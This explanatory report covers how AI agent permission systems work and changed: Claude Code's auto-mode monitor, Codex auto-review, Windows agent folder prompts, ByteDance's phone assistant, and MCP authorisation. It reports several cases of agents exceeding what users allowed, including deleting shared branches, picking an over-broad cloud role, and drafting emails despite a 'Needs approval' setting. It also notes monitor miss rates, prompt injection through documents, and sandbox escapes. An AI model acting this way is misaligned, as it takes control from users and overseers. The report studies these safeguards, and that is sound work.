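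### What each permission mode allows

Auto mode is one of six permission modes, which Anthropic describes in its documentation. Users can switch between them during a session.

| Mode | What Claude can do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the project and run commands that change nothing |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move, copy and delete files in the project folder |
| Plan | Explore the project and write a plan, but edit nothing until the user approves it |
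| Auto | Edit project files, and take other actions that pass the automatic check |
| Don't ask | Take only actions that need no approval or that the user approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Take almost any action, with no prompts and no automatic check |

In "don't ask" mode, Claude Code refuses any action that would need a permission prompt, rather than allowing it without one. This suits automated jobs where nobody is there to answer.

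Users can also write rules that have Claude Code allow, ask about or deny particular tools or commands. A "deny" rule works in every mode, including bypass. The permission mode determines who approves a command, and the sandbox, a separate control that works alongside the modes, limits the files and websites the command can reach.

### How the automatic check decides

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic gives examples from its own log of incidents. In one, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning versions of the code that people had set aside. Claude tried to delete a group of them from the team's shared server. In auto mode, this would happen:

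1. Claude lists the branches. Listing them changes nothing, so it goes ahead without a check.
2. Claude prepares a command to delete several of them. Claude Code looks for a rule of the user's that covers it and finds none.
3. The second model receives the user's messages and Claude's commands. It does not receive Claude's explanations, so Claude cannot talk it into approving the deletion.
4. The model first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. Because it flags this command, it then considers the same information more carefully.
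5. It blocks the command, since the request was vague and the deletion would be permanent. Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.

If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

A user can also lift many blocks by telling Claude that the action is allowed. The message has to name the action and what makes it dangerous, and it normally covers that action once, much like a one-time grant on a phone. Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling Claude not to publish any code. But Claude Code doesn't store these limits as rules, so it can lose a limit if it drops the message when shortening a long conversation to save space.

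When Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user might have asked Claude to tidy up a proposed change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history.

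Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Why Anthropic stopped relying on prompts

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic contrasts this with Claude's plans, which users reject 39% of the time.

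That comparison is weaker than it looks, because rejecting a plan is the normal way to ask for a better one. The button for it is labeled "No, keep planning", and a developer might reject a safe plan because it would take too long. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with one proposal for a whole task than with a stream of separate commands.

Anthropic's other figures show that many users had already given up on prompts:

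- In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
- Some of these rules allowed any command at all. Many more allowed any program written in Python or a similar language, which in practice permits nearly as much.
- 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.
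- A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Auto mode can be stricter than what the people behind these figures had before. While it is on, it sets aside their broadest rules and checks commands that would otherwise run unchecked. People who had saved bypass mode as their default had the least protection, and they could keep that mode by declining the offer to switch.

According to Anthropic, experienced users approved Claude's actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted Claude more often while it worked. Some had stopped approving actions in advance and instead watched for trouble, which takes skill and gets harder when several agents work at once.

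A survey of 203 coding agent users suggests that even careful people neglect permissions. In CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Reviewing the finished code would not tell them whether the agent had also read private files or sent data elsewhere.

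Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the change. An agent that can work for hours without stopping is more useful, and business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. Those customers may have been more active to begin with, so auto mode may not have caused the whole increase.

### People and the automatic check on the same commands

Before changing the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a practice environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run that command, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automatic check.

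The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, which is enough to work out all four combinations:

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits with approval fatigue. But they approved about five in six dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Showing testers fewer prompts, as the sandbox does, might not have helped much.

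The testers probably did worse in the practice environment than people would at work, because they had no files of their own to lose and may have wanted to finish a paid job quickly. The choice of commands may also have favoured the automatic check. A clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise than one whose danger depends on what the user meant, and the check had missed 17% of Anthropic's real cases of the second kind. Even so, these limits don't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

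From May to June 2026, Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The model scored how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 out of 10 meant damage about as serious as deleting rows from a company's live database.

Harm at that level or above, which the user had not explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference was similar at every severity level Anthropic tested.

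The flagged sessions were not a random sample, so these percentages do not measure how often ordinary sessions go wrong. They also cannot show how much of the difference auto mode caused. Users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The safety systems may also have flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, which would lower the auto mode percentage without making anyone safer. The result is encouraging mainly because the experiment, which did not have this problem, found a difference in the same direction.

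In one of the examples Anthropic's staff supplied, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The automatic check detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

### Approvals that users could not see or withdraw

While Anthropic was preparing to make auto mode the default, two University of Washington researchers, Michael and Roesner, were testing permissions in five commercial agents. Their paper, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), covers the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, but not Claude Code. Using new accounts, they gave each agent access to an email account or a folder if the agent offered that permission. They then tried each setting, withdrew the access and checked whether it had ended.

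The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". The researchers chose "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but when they asked Claude to write one, it created the draft without asking for approval. A log in the browser recorded that no approval was required. When they asked Claude about it, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They saw this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on July 2, 2026.

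A person who chooses "Needs approval" expects to see a prompt, even for something harmless like an unsent draft they asked for. Users could rule out these silent approvals only by blocking the tool entirely. Claude Code's auto mode is more transparent, since users can see when it is on and turn it off.

The researchers found that once they let Claude Cowork delete files in a folder, that session kept the permission. A new session started without it, but reopening the old one from the app's history restored it. As far as they could tell, they could remove it permanently only through the computer's operating system or by uninstalling the app. Eleven years ago, Android 6.0 users could withdraw such a permission in the phone's settings.

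In chat mode, ChatGPT asked about every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controlled a browser on OpenAI's computers, had no permission settings. It opened Gmail without asking, although chat mode would have needed permission.

Michael and Roesner concluded that these products make people choose between constant prompts and automatic decisions that they can barely see or control. They tested only a few tasks on each product, and companies change these products often, so some of the faults may be gone. Their criticism of permissions that users cannot withdraw matters however a company handles approvals, because an automatic check does not help someone who wants to end an agent's access to a folder.

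### Codex keeps a person as the default reviewer

Codex also began with stricter and looser presets. *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026) lists three early ones, "suggest", "auto-edit" and "full-auto", and gives their equivalents in the two settings that later replaced them. One sets the limits of the sandbox, and the other determines when Codex asks for approval.

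OpenAI diagnosed much the same problem as Anthropic. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes users who turned off all limits, approved commands they did not understand, or allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had given standing approval to a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no restrictions.

In April 2026, OpenAI released auto-review, in which a separate agent considers requests to go beyond the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

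1. Codex carries out 9,280 of the actions inside the sandbox, where they need no approval.
2. The other 720 would go beyond it. Under manual approval, each would interrupt the user.
3. Auto-review approves 713 of these and refuses seven.
4. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stops to ask the user after the other three.

The user therefore sees three prompts instead of 720. In a test, auto-review stopped 90.3% of invented cases of an agent going too far. This is close to the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, but the two companies used different cases, so the figures do not show which check is better.

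OpenAI has not made auto-review the default. In a September 2026 guide to permission modes, it recommends starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks. This mode lets Codex edit files in the current project and run routine commands, but Codex must ask before using the internet or leaving the project folder. The other two modes are auto-review, which the menu calls "Approve for me", and full access. Desktop app users have to enable each of these in the settings before it appears in the menu, and then they still have to select it. According to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*, auto-review checks are free for people signed in with a ChatGPT account, so these users have no need to avoid auto-review because of cost.

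Codex can more easily keep a person as the default reviewer because its sandbox is on from the start. In OpenAI's example, the sandbox handled 93% of actions without anyone having to approve them. Claude Code's sandbox was optional when it came out, so many of its users saw prompts for commands that Codex would have run inside its sandbox.

OpenAI has tightened some of Codex's settings too. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) describes changes from August 2026 that removed the "full-auto" shortcut and made the sandbox refuse access whenever it cannot determine which rule applies. The sandbox had previously allowed some such requests. Vaughan warns that Linux users may see new errors where Codex had relied on that access, much as Android apps failed when Google began enforcing rules they had never had to follow.

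### Why people's own rules blocked less

People could write their own rules in advance instead of approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested user-written rules with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software.

All participants supervised an imaginary assistant through the same day of email, travel and shopping. It attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking an airport ride the user had asked for. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

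The first group approved or refused each action. For the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left the participant to decide on the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Every action approved by hand | Automatic check | Own rules |
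|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustments, they blocked 20 percentage points fewer than people who decided case by case, a statistically significant difference. They also blocked about 15 points fewer than the automatic check, but that difference was not significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

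Most of the rules left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 unrequested actions the group faced, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

The group that could set rules did worse than the first group because they approved more of what they saw. For example, 61% of those who saw a prompt for the lounge pass approved it, compared with 32% in the first group. Choosing "ask" does not explain the worse result, since it should only have returned people to deciding case by case. Part of the gap in approval rates could arise because the strictest people chose "never" and so saw no prompt. But that cannot explain the group's lower total, which includes everything their "never" rules blocked.

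The experiment cannot show why the people who wrote rules approved more. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger. They felt about as much in control as the other groups, although they had stopped fewer actions.

Private information was the category where a "never" rule would most clearly have helped. Participants had requested neither of the actions in this category, so the rule would not have blocked anything they asked for. Only 10 of 35 chose it, and 23 chose "ask". They could not have known this in advance, and someone might reasonably want an assistant to read a bank statement one day. Yan suggests letting people build narrower rules from their earlier answers, such as allowing messages to one person while still asking about everyone else.

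Participants in the study worked through one imaginary day in about 11 minutes, and nobody risked real money or messages. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the original random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

Yan's participants, who were asked to approve every action, stopped about 60% of the unrequested ones, while Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants saw just 18 prompts, written in everyday language, and more than a third of the prompts were for something they had not requested. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command in a long series of routine ones. People evidently review an agent's actions much better when the prompts are few and clear, and when they often have a reason to refuse.

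Anthropic notes that its figures apply only to Claude Code, where most users can read a command. When it announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps, it did not publish a similar comparison for their users.

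## How agent access was changed on Windows, on a Chinese phone and in tool connectors

Claude Code and Codex mostly work in a programmer's project folder. In late 2025, Microsoft and the Chinese company ByteDance, which owns TikTok, previewed agents that could work with a person's documents, apps and accounts. Microsoft added a permission prompt 18 days after the first testers began to receive its agent. ByteDance withdrew some of its agent's functions within about a week because other companies' apps blocked the agent. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Its maintainers revised its authorisation rules four times over a longer period, but they cannot make anyone adopt a new version.

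### Six folders and one setting

In October 2025, Microsoft announced that its AI assistant, Copilot, would soon be able to work on files stored on a Windows computer. The feature, Copilot Actions, clicks, types and scrolls through apps as a person would. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that the agent has its own Windows account and its own desktop, the "agent workspace". Windows already uses accounts to keep one family member out of another's files, so it can apply the same checks to an agent. The separate account also helps distinguish the agent's actions from the person's afterwards.

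Microsoft wanted these limits partly because instructions hidden in a document can make an agent send private files to a stranger. An agent tidying a Downloads folder may well come across such a document.

Copilot Actions began rolling out to testers on November 17 through the Windows Insider programme, which lets volunteers try unfinished versions of Windows. According to Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025), the preview excluded the European Economic Area, and users could attach specific files or folders to a task.

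The feature was off by default, and an administrator had to turn on a setting called "Experimental agentic features", which then applied to everyone who used the computer. Brink's tutorial *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11* preserves Microsoft's instructions from November. If an agent needed files from the user's personal folders, Windows granted it read and write access to Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Videos, Pictures and Music "when the setting is enabled". The instructions told people who wanted to limit that access to turn the whole feature off.

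This was all or nothing, like Android's old installation list, and on a shared computer the administrator chose for everyone. The news site Windows Latest criticised the arrangement, warning that Windows would give agents access to people's documents by default once the setting was on.

### The prompt that arrived in December

On December 5, Microsoft updated its instructions. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that, from preview build 26100.7344, Windows asks the user before it gives an agent access to the six folders. If someone asks Copilot to rename their holiday photos, this happens:

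1. Copilot starts work in its own account, which has no access to the user's Pictures folder.
2. It requests access, and Windows displays a prompt.
3. If the user agrees, Copilot can work on the photos. The same answer also opens Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Videos and Music.

Each agent also has its own settings page, where the user can choose how Windows handles later requests:

- "Allow Always" gives the agent access whenever it needs the folders.
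- "Ask every time" brings up a prompt at each request.
- "Never allow" refuses every request.

Windows Latest found that the prompt at first had a "Not now" button but no option to refuse permanently, so anyone who wanted to do that had to open the settings.

Users can give different agents different permissions, but they cannot give an agent access to Pictures without also giving it access to Documents. Under this permission, someone who wants an agent to rename their photos must also expose any tax records they keep in Documents. Apple had removed a similar all-or-nothing choice from photo access five years earlier, but Microsoft's instructions still described access to the six folders as a single choice in June 2026.

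Some access needs no prompt. An agent's account can open any folder that every account on the computer can open, such as a public folder where a family keeps shared pictures. By default, it can also use any app installed for all users.

### Whether Microsoft had changed anything

News sites disagreed about whether Microsoft had changed agents' access to files or only clarified it. Windows Report's *Windows 11 AI File Access Triggers Backlash, Microsoft Adds Consent Prompts* described a "major privacy-related change". TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access* wrote that Microsoft had clarified that agents had no access to the folders by default. Windows Latest wrote both that Microsoft's earlier instructions had been unclear and that Microsoft was adding a consent step after the site had asked it for comment.

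Microsoft's own note on the update mentions only support for agent connectors, which link agents to apps, and not file access. Its earlier statements could support either view:

| Date | What Microsoft had published about the folders |
|---|---|
| October 16, 2025 | Agents get only what the user explicitly permits, but Copilot "will have access" to folders such as Documents, and needs authorisation only for data outside them |
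| November 2025 | Agents "can request and get access" to six folders, and Windows grants it when the setting is on |
| November 18, 2025 | Agents "will have access" to folders such as Documents |
| December 5, 2025 | Windows asks for consent by default in newer preview builds |

The November 18 wording comes from Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025). The statements are consistent if Microsoft counted turning on the setting as explicit permission, and if an agent's "request" went to Windows, not to the user. In that case, the December version did change the software, because users now decided about each agent separately.

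The build number is the best evidence for a change, because Microsoft would have had no reason to limit its description of the prompt to newer builds if Windows had always shown it. The updated page also still has the old instruction to turn the feature off, next to the new choices.

Windows Latest may have prompted Microsoft to rewrite the page, but probably not to change the software. Microsoft had already promised in October to add more detailed controls during the preview, and a new prompt with its own settings pages would have been hard to build in the few weeks between the criticism and the update.

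Microsoft made the correction 50 days after announcing Copilot Actions. It could move quickly because the feature was optional and only testers had it, and there were few existing agents that a change could break. Even in April 2026, only the Microsoft 365 app supported a later feature for running agents from the Windows taskbar, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 taskbar agents* (2026).

### From prompts to containers

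Microsoft is moving more slowly with ordinary Windows programs. Its *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (February 2026) announced that Windows would ask before an app used files, the camera or the microphone, "just like on your smartphone", and would let users withdraw permission later. The prompts will affect more than a billion devices and millions of apps, some designed decades ago. Microsoft therefore plans to begin by showing people what apps and agents do, and promises that well-behaved apps will keep working while developers adapt. It gave no date for completing the change.

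Microsoft has also built a control for agents that does not depend on prompts. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers in June. A developer or an employer's IT department lists the files and internet addresses an agent may use, and Windows blocks everything else. The containers became generally available in October.

*Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's October announcement, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent is allowed to change the site's code and to read the live server's settings to understand how the site runs. It might decide that the quickest way to finish is to change those settings, which could break the site. The container would still block the change, because the agent cannot edit its own limits.

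A container avoids approval fatigue, but the user no longer decides what the agent may do. At home, users get the limits the agent's developer chose, if the developer uses containers at all. Employers can require containers on work computers.

Microsoft notes that language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes, and it plans to add a stronger kind of container, based on small virtual machines, for riskier work.

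### A phone assistant that pressed the buttons

On December 1, 2025, ByteDance released a preview of its Doubao Phone Assistant on ZTE's Nubia M153 phone. Users could tell it to order a takeaway, book tickets, compare prices or reply to WeChat messages, according to China Daily (2025). The commentator Xiong reports in *When AI Wants to Be Your New Portal* that the first 30,000 phones sold out within a day at 3,499 yuan (about $493), and that resellers were soon asking up to 7,999 yuan.

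Android's sandbox normally prevents one app from operating another. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* explains that the phone let the assistant bypass this restriction by giving it INJECT_EVENTS, a permission usually reserved for the manufacturer's own system software. The permission lets a program send touches to any app as though a finger had made them. The assistant could also read the screen, so it could find the "Order" button in a food app, press it, read the next page and continue.

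Users cannot grant this permission to an ordinary downloaded app. ByteDance therefore needed a phone maker's cooperation, Caixin Global (2025) reported on the day of the release. ZTE had reason to cooperate because it had been losing market share for years and hoped that AI phones would make it relevant again, according to a later Caixin Global report.

On the evening of December 2, users began reporting trouble with their WeChat accounts. In *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*, Li, Lv and Zheng (2025) describe an error message about "an abnormality in the login environment", after which WeChat logged people out. Other apps, including the Agricultural Bank of China's, reportedly blocked the assistant too. By December 6, Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and several of its sister apps were reportedly refusing logins from the phone (Pandaily, *Doubao AI Phone Faces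 App Compatibility Issues Following Launch*, 2025). Alibaba's payment service, Alipay, blocked it too.

The restrictions could last after the assistant's attempt to use an app. One user told Tech Edition (2025) that he could still log in by hand, but that his accounts would be limited or flagged once the assistant had tried to control them. This is a serious penalty for the many people in China who use WeChat for payments and bookings as well as messages.

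By December 8, ByteDance had removed the assistant's ability to control WeChat. It also disabled functions in financial apps and games, according to OECD's *ByteDance AI Smartphone Triggers App Restrictions and User Harms in China* (2025), an automatically written entry in a database of AI incidents. China Daily reports that ByteDance suspended the assistant in some competitive games to keep them fair.

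Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered its existing security checks. This is plausible, because criminals and people who cheat at games also use programs that imitate touches, and an automatic check might not distinguish these programs from an assistant. But Tencent could presumably have adjusted its checks if it had wanted the assistant to work.

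### Who had agreed to the assistant

Android's engineers describe permission as an agreement between the user, the developer and the platform. On the Nubia phone, the user and the phone's maker, ZTE, had agreed to let the assistant operate WeChat, but Tencent, WeChat's developer, had not. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, said in an interview published by the university that he was surprised ZTE had granted such deep access without app developers' consent.

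A company that wants other programs to use its app normally writes functions for them to call, and can decide what those functions do. The Doubao assistant operated apps through the screen instead, so developers received no request they could accept or refuse, and could only try to detect the assistant and block it.

There is a good case that the user's consent should be enough. The account belongs to the user, who could press the same buttons by hand. An assistant that presses them might greatly help someone who has difficulty using a touchscreen.

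A bank has to decide whether an order to transfer money came from its customer, and an assistant that imitates the customer's touches makes this harder. Varakantham also asked who is responsible when an assistant makes a mistake in an action the user did not explicitly approve. In WeChat, the assistant could read messages from the user's friends, who had not agreed to this.

App companies also had money at stake. They earn less from advertising if people spend less time in their apps, and an assistant that compares prices across shops can ignore the adverts. Lawfare describes the dispute partly as a contest over whether ByteDance would get the traffic and data that Tencent had kept inside WeChat. These financial interests make it hard to tell how much of the blocking was about security.

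Whatever the app companies' motives, they could act because their services run on their own servers. A phone permission can let an assistant press "Pay", but the payment company still decides whether the payment goes through. ZTE had given the assistant almost complete control of the phone's screen, yet ByteDance had to withdraw functions within days.

Varakantham expects assistants and apps to coexist only if both sides make concessions, for example if assistants pay to use special interfaces and share their revenue. With such interfaces, a bank could let an assistant check a balance but not make a transfer. A large company could also charge a rival's assistant more than its own, or refuse it access.

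Ordinary phone permissions do little to solve this problem. Google's recent store rule on contacts applies to AI assistants too, but it doesn't cover whether an assistant may operate another company's app.

### How tool connectors got a sign-in system

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets companies deliberately offer functions to agents. For instance, a company that runs an online calendar can set up an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools for agents and carries out their requests. The software that connects an agent to the server is called the client.

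The first version of the standard, dated November 5, 2024, had no framework for authorisation. It did not set out how a user could let an agent into an online account, so developers had to arrange this themselves. The Model Context Protocol (2025) change log for March 2025 records the addition of a framework based on OAuth 2.1, a version of the system that many websites use to let one service into an account on another. For the calendar, it works roughly like this:

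1. The agent's client contacts the calendar's server, which replies that it needs authorisation.
2. The client opens a sign-in page in the user's browser. The user logs in there, so the agent never sees the password.
3. The page shows what the agent wants to do, such as read appointments, and the user agrees.
4. The client receives an access token, a code that stands for this permission, and sends it with each request.

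The same version added labels for tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". A client can use them to decide when to ask the user for approval. But the company that provides the tool writes the label, so a dishonest company could label a tool harmless even if it deletes files.

The maintainers have revised the authorisation rules in every version since:

| Version | Main change to authorisation | Time since the previous version |
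|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | First framework, based on OAuth 2.1 | 4½ months |
| June 18, 2025 | Clients must state which server a token is for | Almost 3 months |
| November 25, 2025 | Servers can request further permissions when they need them | 5 months |
| July 28, 2026 | Stricter authorisation rules | 8 months |

The June 2025 version addressed the theft of tokens. Suppose a user connects an agent to a calendar and to a weather tool run by a criminal. If the client were tricked into sending the calendar's token to the weather server, the criminal could use it to read the user's appointments. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) change log, clients must now name the intended server when they request a token. A token issued for the weather tool will then fail at the calendar, provided the calendar's server checks the name.

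The June version also separated the server that provides a tool from the one that issues tokens, so a company could use its existing sign-in system instead of building another for agents.

In November 2025, the MCP maintainers added "incremental scope consent" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). An agent can start with permission to read the calendar. If the user later asks it to add a meeting, the server refuses the request and specifies the further permission needed, which the client can then ask the user to grant. Android took seven years to make a similar change, from listing permissions at installation to requesting them during use. The MCP maintainers took a year, partly because they were writing a standard and did not have to update anyone's software themselves.

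### New versions and old servers

By 2026, changing the standard had become harder. The maintainers published a trial version on May 21 and the final one on July 28. According to the software company WorkOS (2026), they left about ten weeks between the two so that developers could test the changes. *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (Model Context Protocol) calls this the largest revision since the standard's launch.

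Much of what changed in the new version of the Model Context Protocol had little to do with permissions. In earlier versions, a client and a server began by exchanging messages to agree on how they would communicate. The new version removes this exchange and includes the necessary details in each request (Model Context Protocol change log, 2026). A server that waits for the opening messages therefore needs new code before it can use the new version.

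WorkOS wrote that the new version "rewrites" the authorisation rules, while the list of posts on the official Model Context Protocol blog describes the change as "hardening". WorkOS sells sign-in services to developers, so it benefits if they think they have a lot of work to do.

The revision also marked three older features for retirement. One of them, Roots, let a client tell a server which folders to work in, but the standard could not stop the server from opening others. The computer's operating system has to enforce such limits, as it does with Microsoft's containers.

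The trial version came with a formal policy for retiring features, which a widely used standard needs, but the policy does not require anyone to update a server. According to the release note for the trial version, copied in *MCP*, a page that tracks AI releases, the official developer kits would adopt it "at their own pace", and the previous version might stay in use for an "undetermined amount of time". A client and a server can settle on a version they both support, so an agent may follow the 2026 rules when it connects to a calendar and older rules when it connects to a file store.

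The publication dates therefore do not show how many servers follow each version. Nobody can count MCP servers the way Google counts the phones that contact its store, because the servers have no single owner and a company can run one privately for its own staff.

An operating system can add its own rules for the connectors on a computer. Windows keeps a register of local MCP servers. By default, it lists only servers whose developers have signed them and declared what they need to access. Windows runs these servers in the agent workspace and asks for permission before an agent uses them. Developers can bypass these checks for testing.

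Microsoft released the first two connectors, both its own, to testers in December 2025. One lets agents find files through File Explorer, and the other lets them change Windows settings, according to Thurrott's *New Windows 11 Insider Build Brings File Explorer and Settings Connectors*. Users can allow or refuse each connector separately for each agent, which gives them finer control than they have over the six folders.

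## Which lessons from phones carry over to agents

Microsoft added a permission prompt to its Windows agent 18 days after testers began to receive the agent, while Android 10's location option took about six years to reach nine in ten devices. These figures are not directly comparable, because Microsoft's covers only the time until the prompt reached volunteers testing an unfinished feature, not the time until almost everyone had it. A fair comparison has to use the same start and end points for every case and account for what each change did.

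### Dates of the main revisions

For each revision, the table below gives the four dates described in the first section. Near-full coverage again means about nine in ten devices or apps. Numbers after plus signs are months since the previous date, and a question mark means the date or interval is uncertain. For store rules, "released" means the first deadline.

The dates for Android 6.0 come from Eason's *Android M Developer Preview & Tools* (2015) and eWeek's *Google Releases Android Marshmallow to Nexus Users* (2015). Google says it announced its photo rule on October 25, 2023.

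| Revision | First warning | Announced | Released | Near-full coverage | Main driver | Direction | Main breakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android runtime permissions | July 2012 | May 2015 (+34) | October 2015 (+4) | 2017 to 2022? (+18 to 78?) | Easier installation, criticism of the old list | Tighter | Apps crashed without a permission |
| Android 10 location choice | August 2015 | March 2019? (+43?) | September 2019 (+6?) | 2025 (+75 at most) | Apple's example | Tighter | Bluetooth scanning failed |
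| iOS 13 one-time location | Late 2016? | June 2019 (+30?) | September 2019 (+3) | Unknown | Demand for control | Tighter | Gaps in background tracking |
| Android 11 one-time access | August 2015? | February 2020 (+54?) | September 2020 (+7) | Unknown | Apple's example | Tighter | No lasting fault known |
| Google Play review of background location | August 2015? | February 2020 (+54?) | January 2021 (+11) | March 2021 (+2) | Needless requests | Tighter | Transport apps lost stop alerts |
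| Auto-reset on older Android phones | Unknown | September 2021 | January 2022 (+4) | Spring 2022? (+3?) | Forgotten permissions | Tighter | Some background apps needed exemptions |
| iOS 14 limited photos | February 2012 | June 2020 (+100) | September 2020 (+3) | Unknown | Demand for control | Tighter | Apps lost albums and new pictures |
| Google Play photo rule | February 2012? | October 2023 (+140?) | January 2025 (+15) | May 2025 (+4) | Low use of the picker | Tighter | Late developers could not update apps |
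| App Tracking Transparency | Unknown | June 2020 | April 2021 (+10) | After October 2021? | Apple's privacy policy | Tighter | Advertisers could not match sales to adverts |
| Redesigned tracking prompt | October 2020 | August 2026 (+70) | October 2026 (+2) | Not reached | Competition authorities | Mixed | New function crashed in testing |
| Claude Code auto mode by default | October 2025? | August 2026 (+10?) | August 2026 (+0) | Unknown | Approval fatigue | Mixed | Users' broadest rules stopped applying |
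| Codex auto-review | Unknown | April 2026? | April 2026 (+0?) | Optional | Approval fatigue | Looser | None known |
| Windows prompt for six folders | November 2025? | December 2025 (+1?) | December 2025 (+0), testers only | Not reached | Planned controls, press criticism | Tighter | None known |
| Limits on the Doubao assistant | December 2025 | December 2025 (+0) | December 2025 (+0) | December 2025? | Blocking by other apps | Tighter | Assistant could not operate WeChat |
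| 2026 tool-connector rules | Unknown | May 2026 | July 2026 (+2) | Unknown | Security | Tighter | Older servers need new code |

For every phone revision with a known warning date, more time passed between the warning and the announcement than between the announcement and the release. Some of the warnings match their revisions only approximately. For example, the August 2015 study criticised permanent background access in general but did not propose a one-time option.

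The table also leaves out faults that companies have not corrected, so an average of its intervals would make companies look more responsive than they are. For example, Android's permission groups still let an updated app gain permissions without a prompt, 12 years after security experts warned about it, and Google has not announced a correction.

### What made some revisions faster

Google's record offers the best comparison because the company used three delivery routes to reach many of the same phones. Android 10's location option came with an operating system upgrade and took up to 75 months to reach nine in ten devices. The review of background location went through the app store and covered all of Google Play 13 months after its announcement. Google sent the auto-reset through software it updates itself and planned to reach all the older phones in about six and a half months, although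 many older apps were exempt by default.

The power to force adoption therefore explains much of the difference in coverage. Voluntary adoption was slow even when Google offered a good alternative. The technology news site 9to5Google reported that few apps used Android's photo picker before Google began to enforce its photo rule. But this power does not explain why companies took so long to announce changes. Apple could update most iPhones within months, yet it took more than eight years to act on the first warning about photos.

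A change is also easier when few outside products depend on the access, as with the Windows preview. But Apple applied limited photo access to every iPhone app that requested the library, including apps whose developers had not prepared for the change. It could do this without breaking older apps because iOS reported full access to them but returned only the pictures the user had chosen.

Android 6.0, by contrast, let older apps keep using the list of permissions shown at installation, and most popular apps still used it a year and a half later. A system can keep old software running without delaying protection, but letting developers decide when to give up the old access does delay it.

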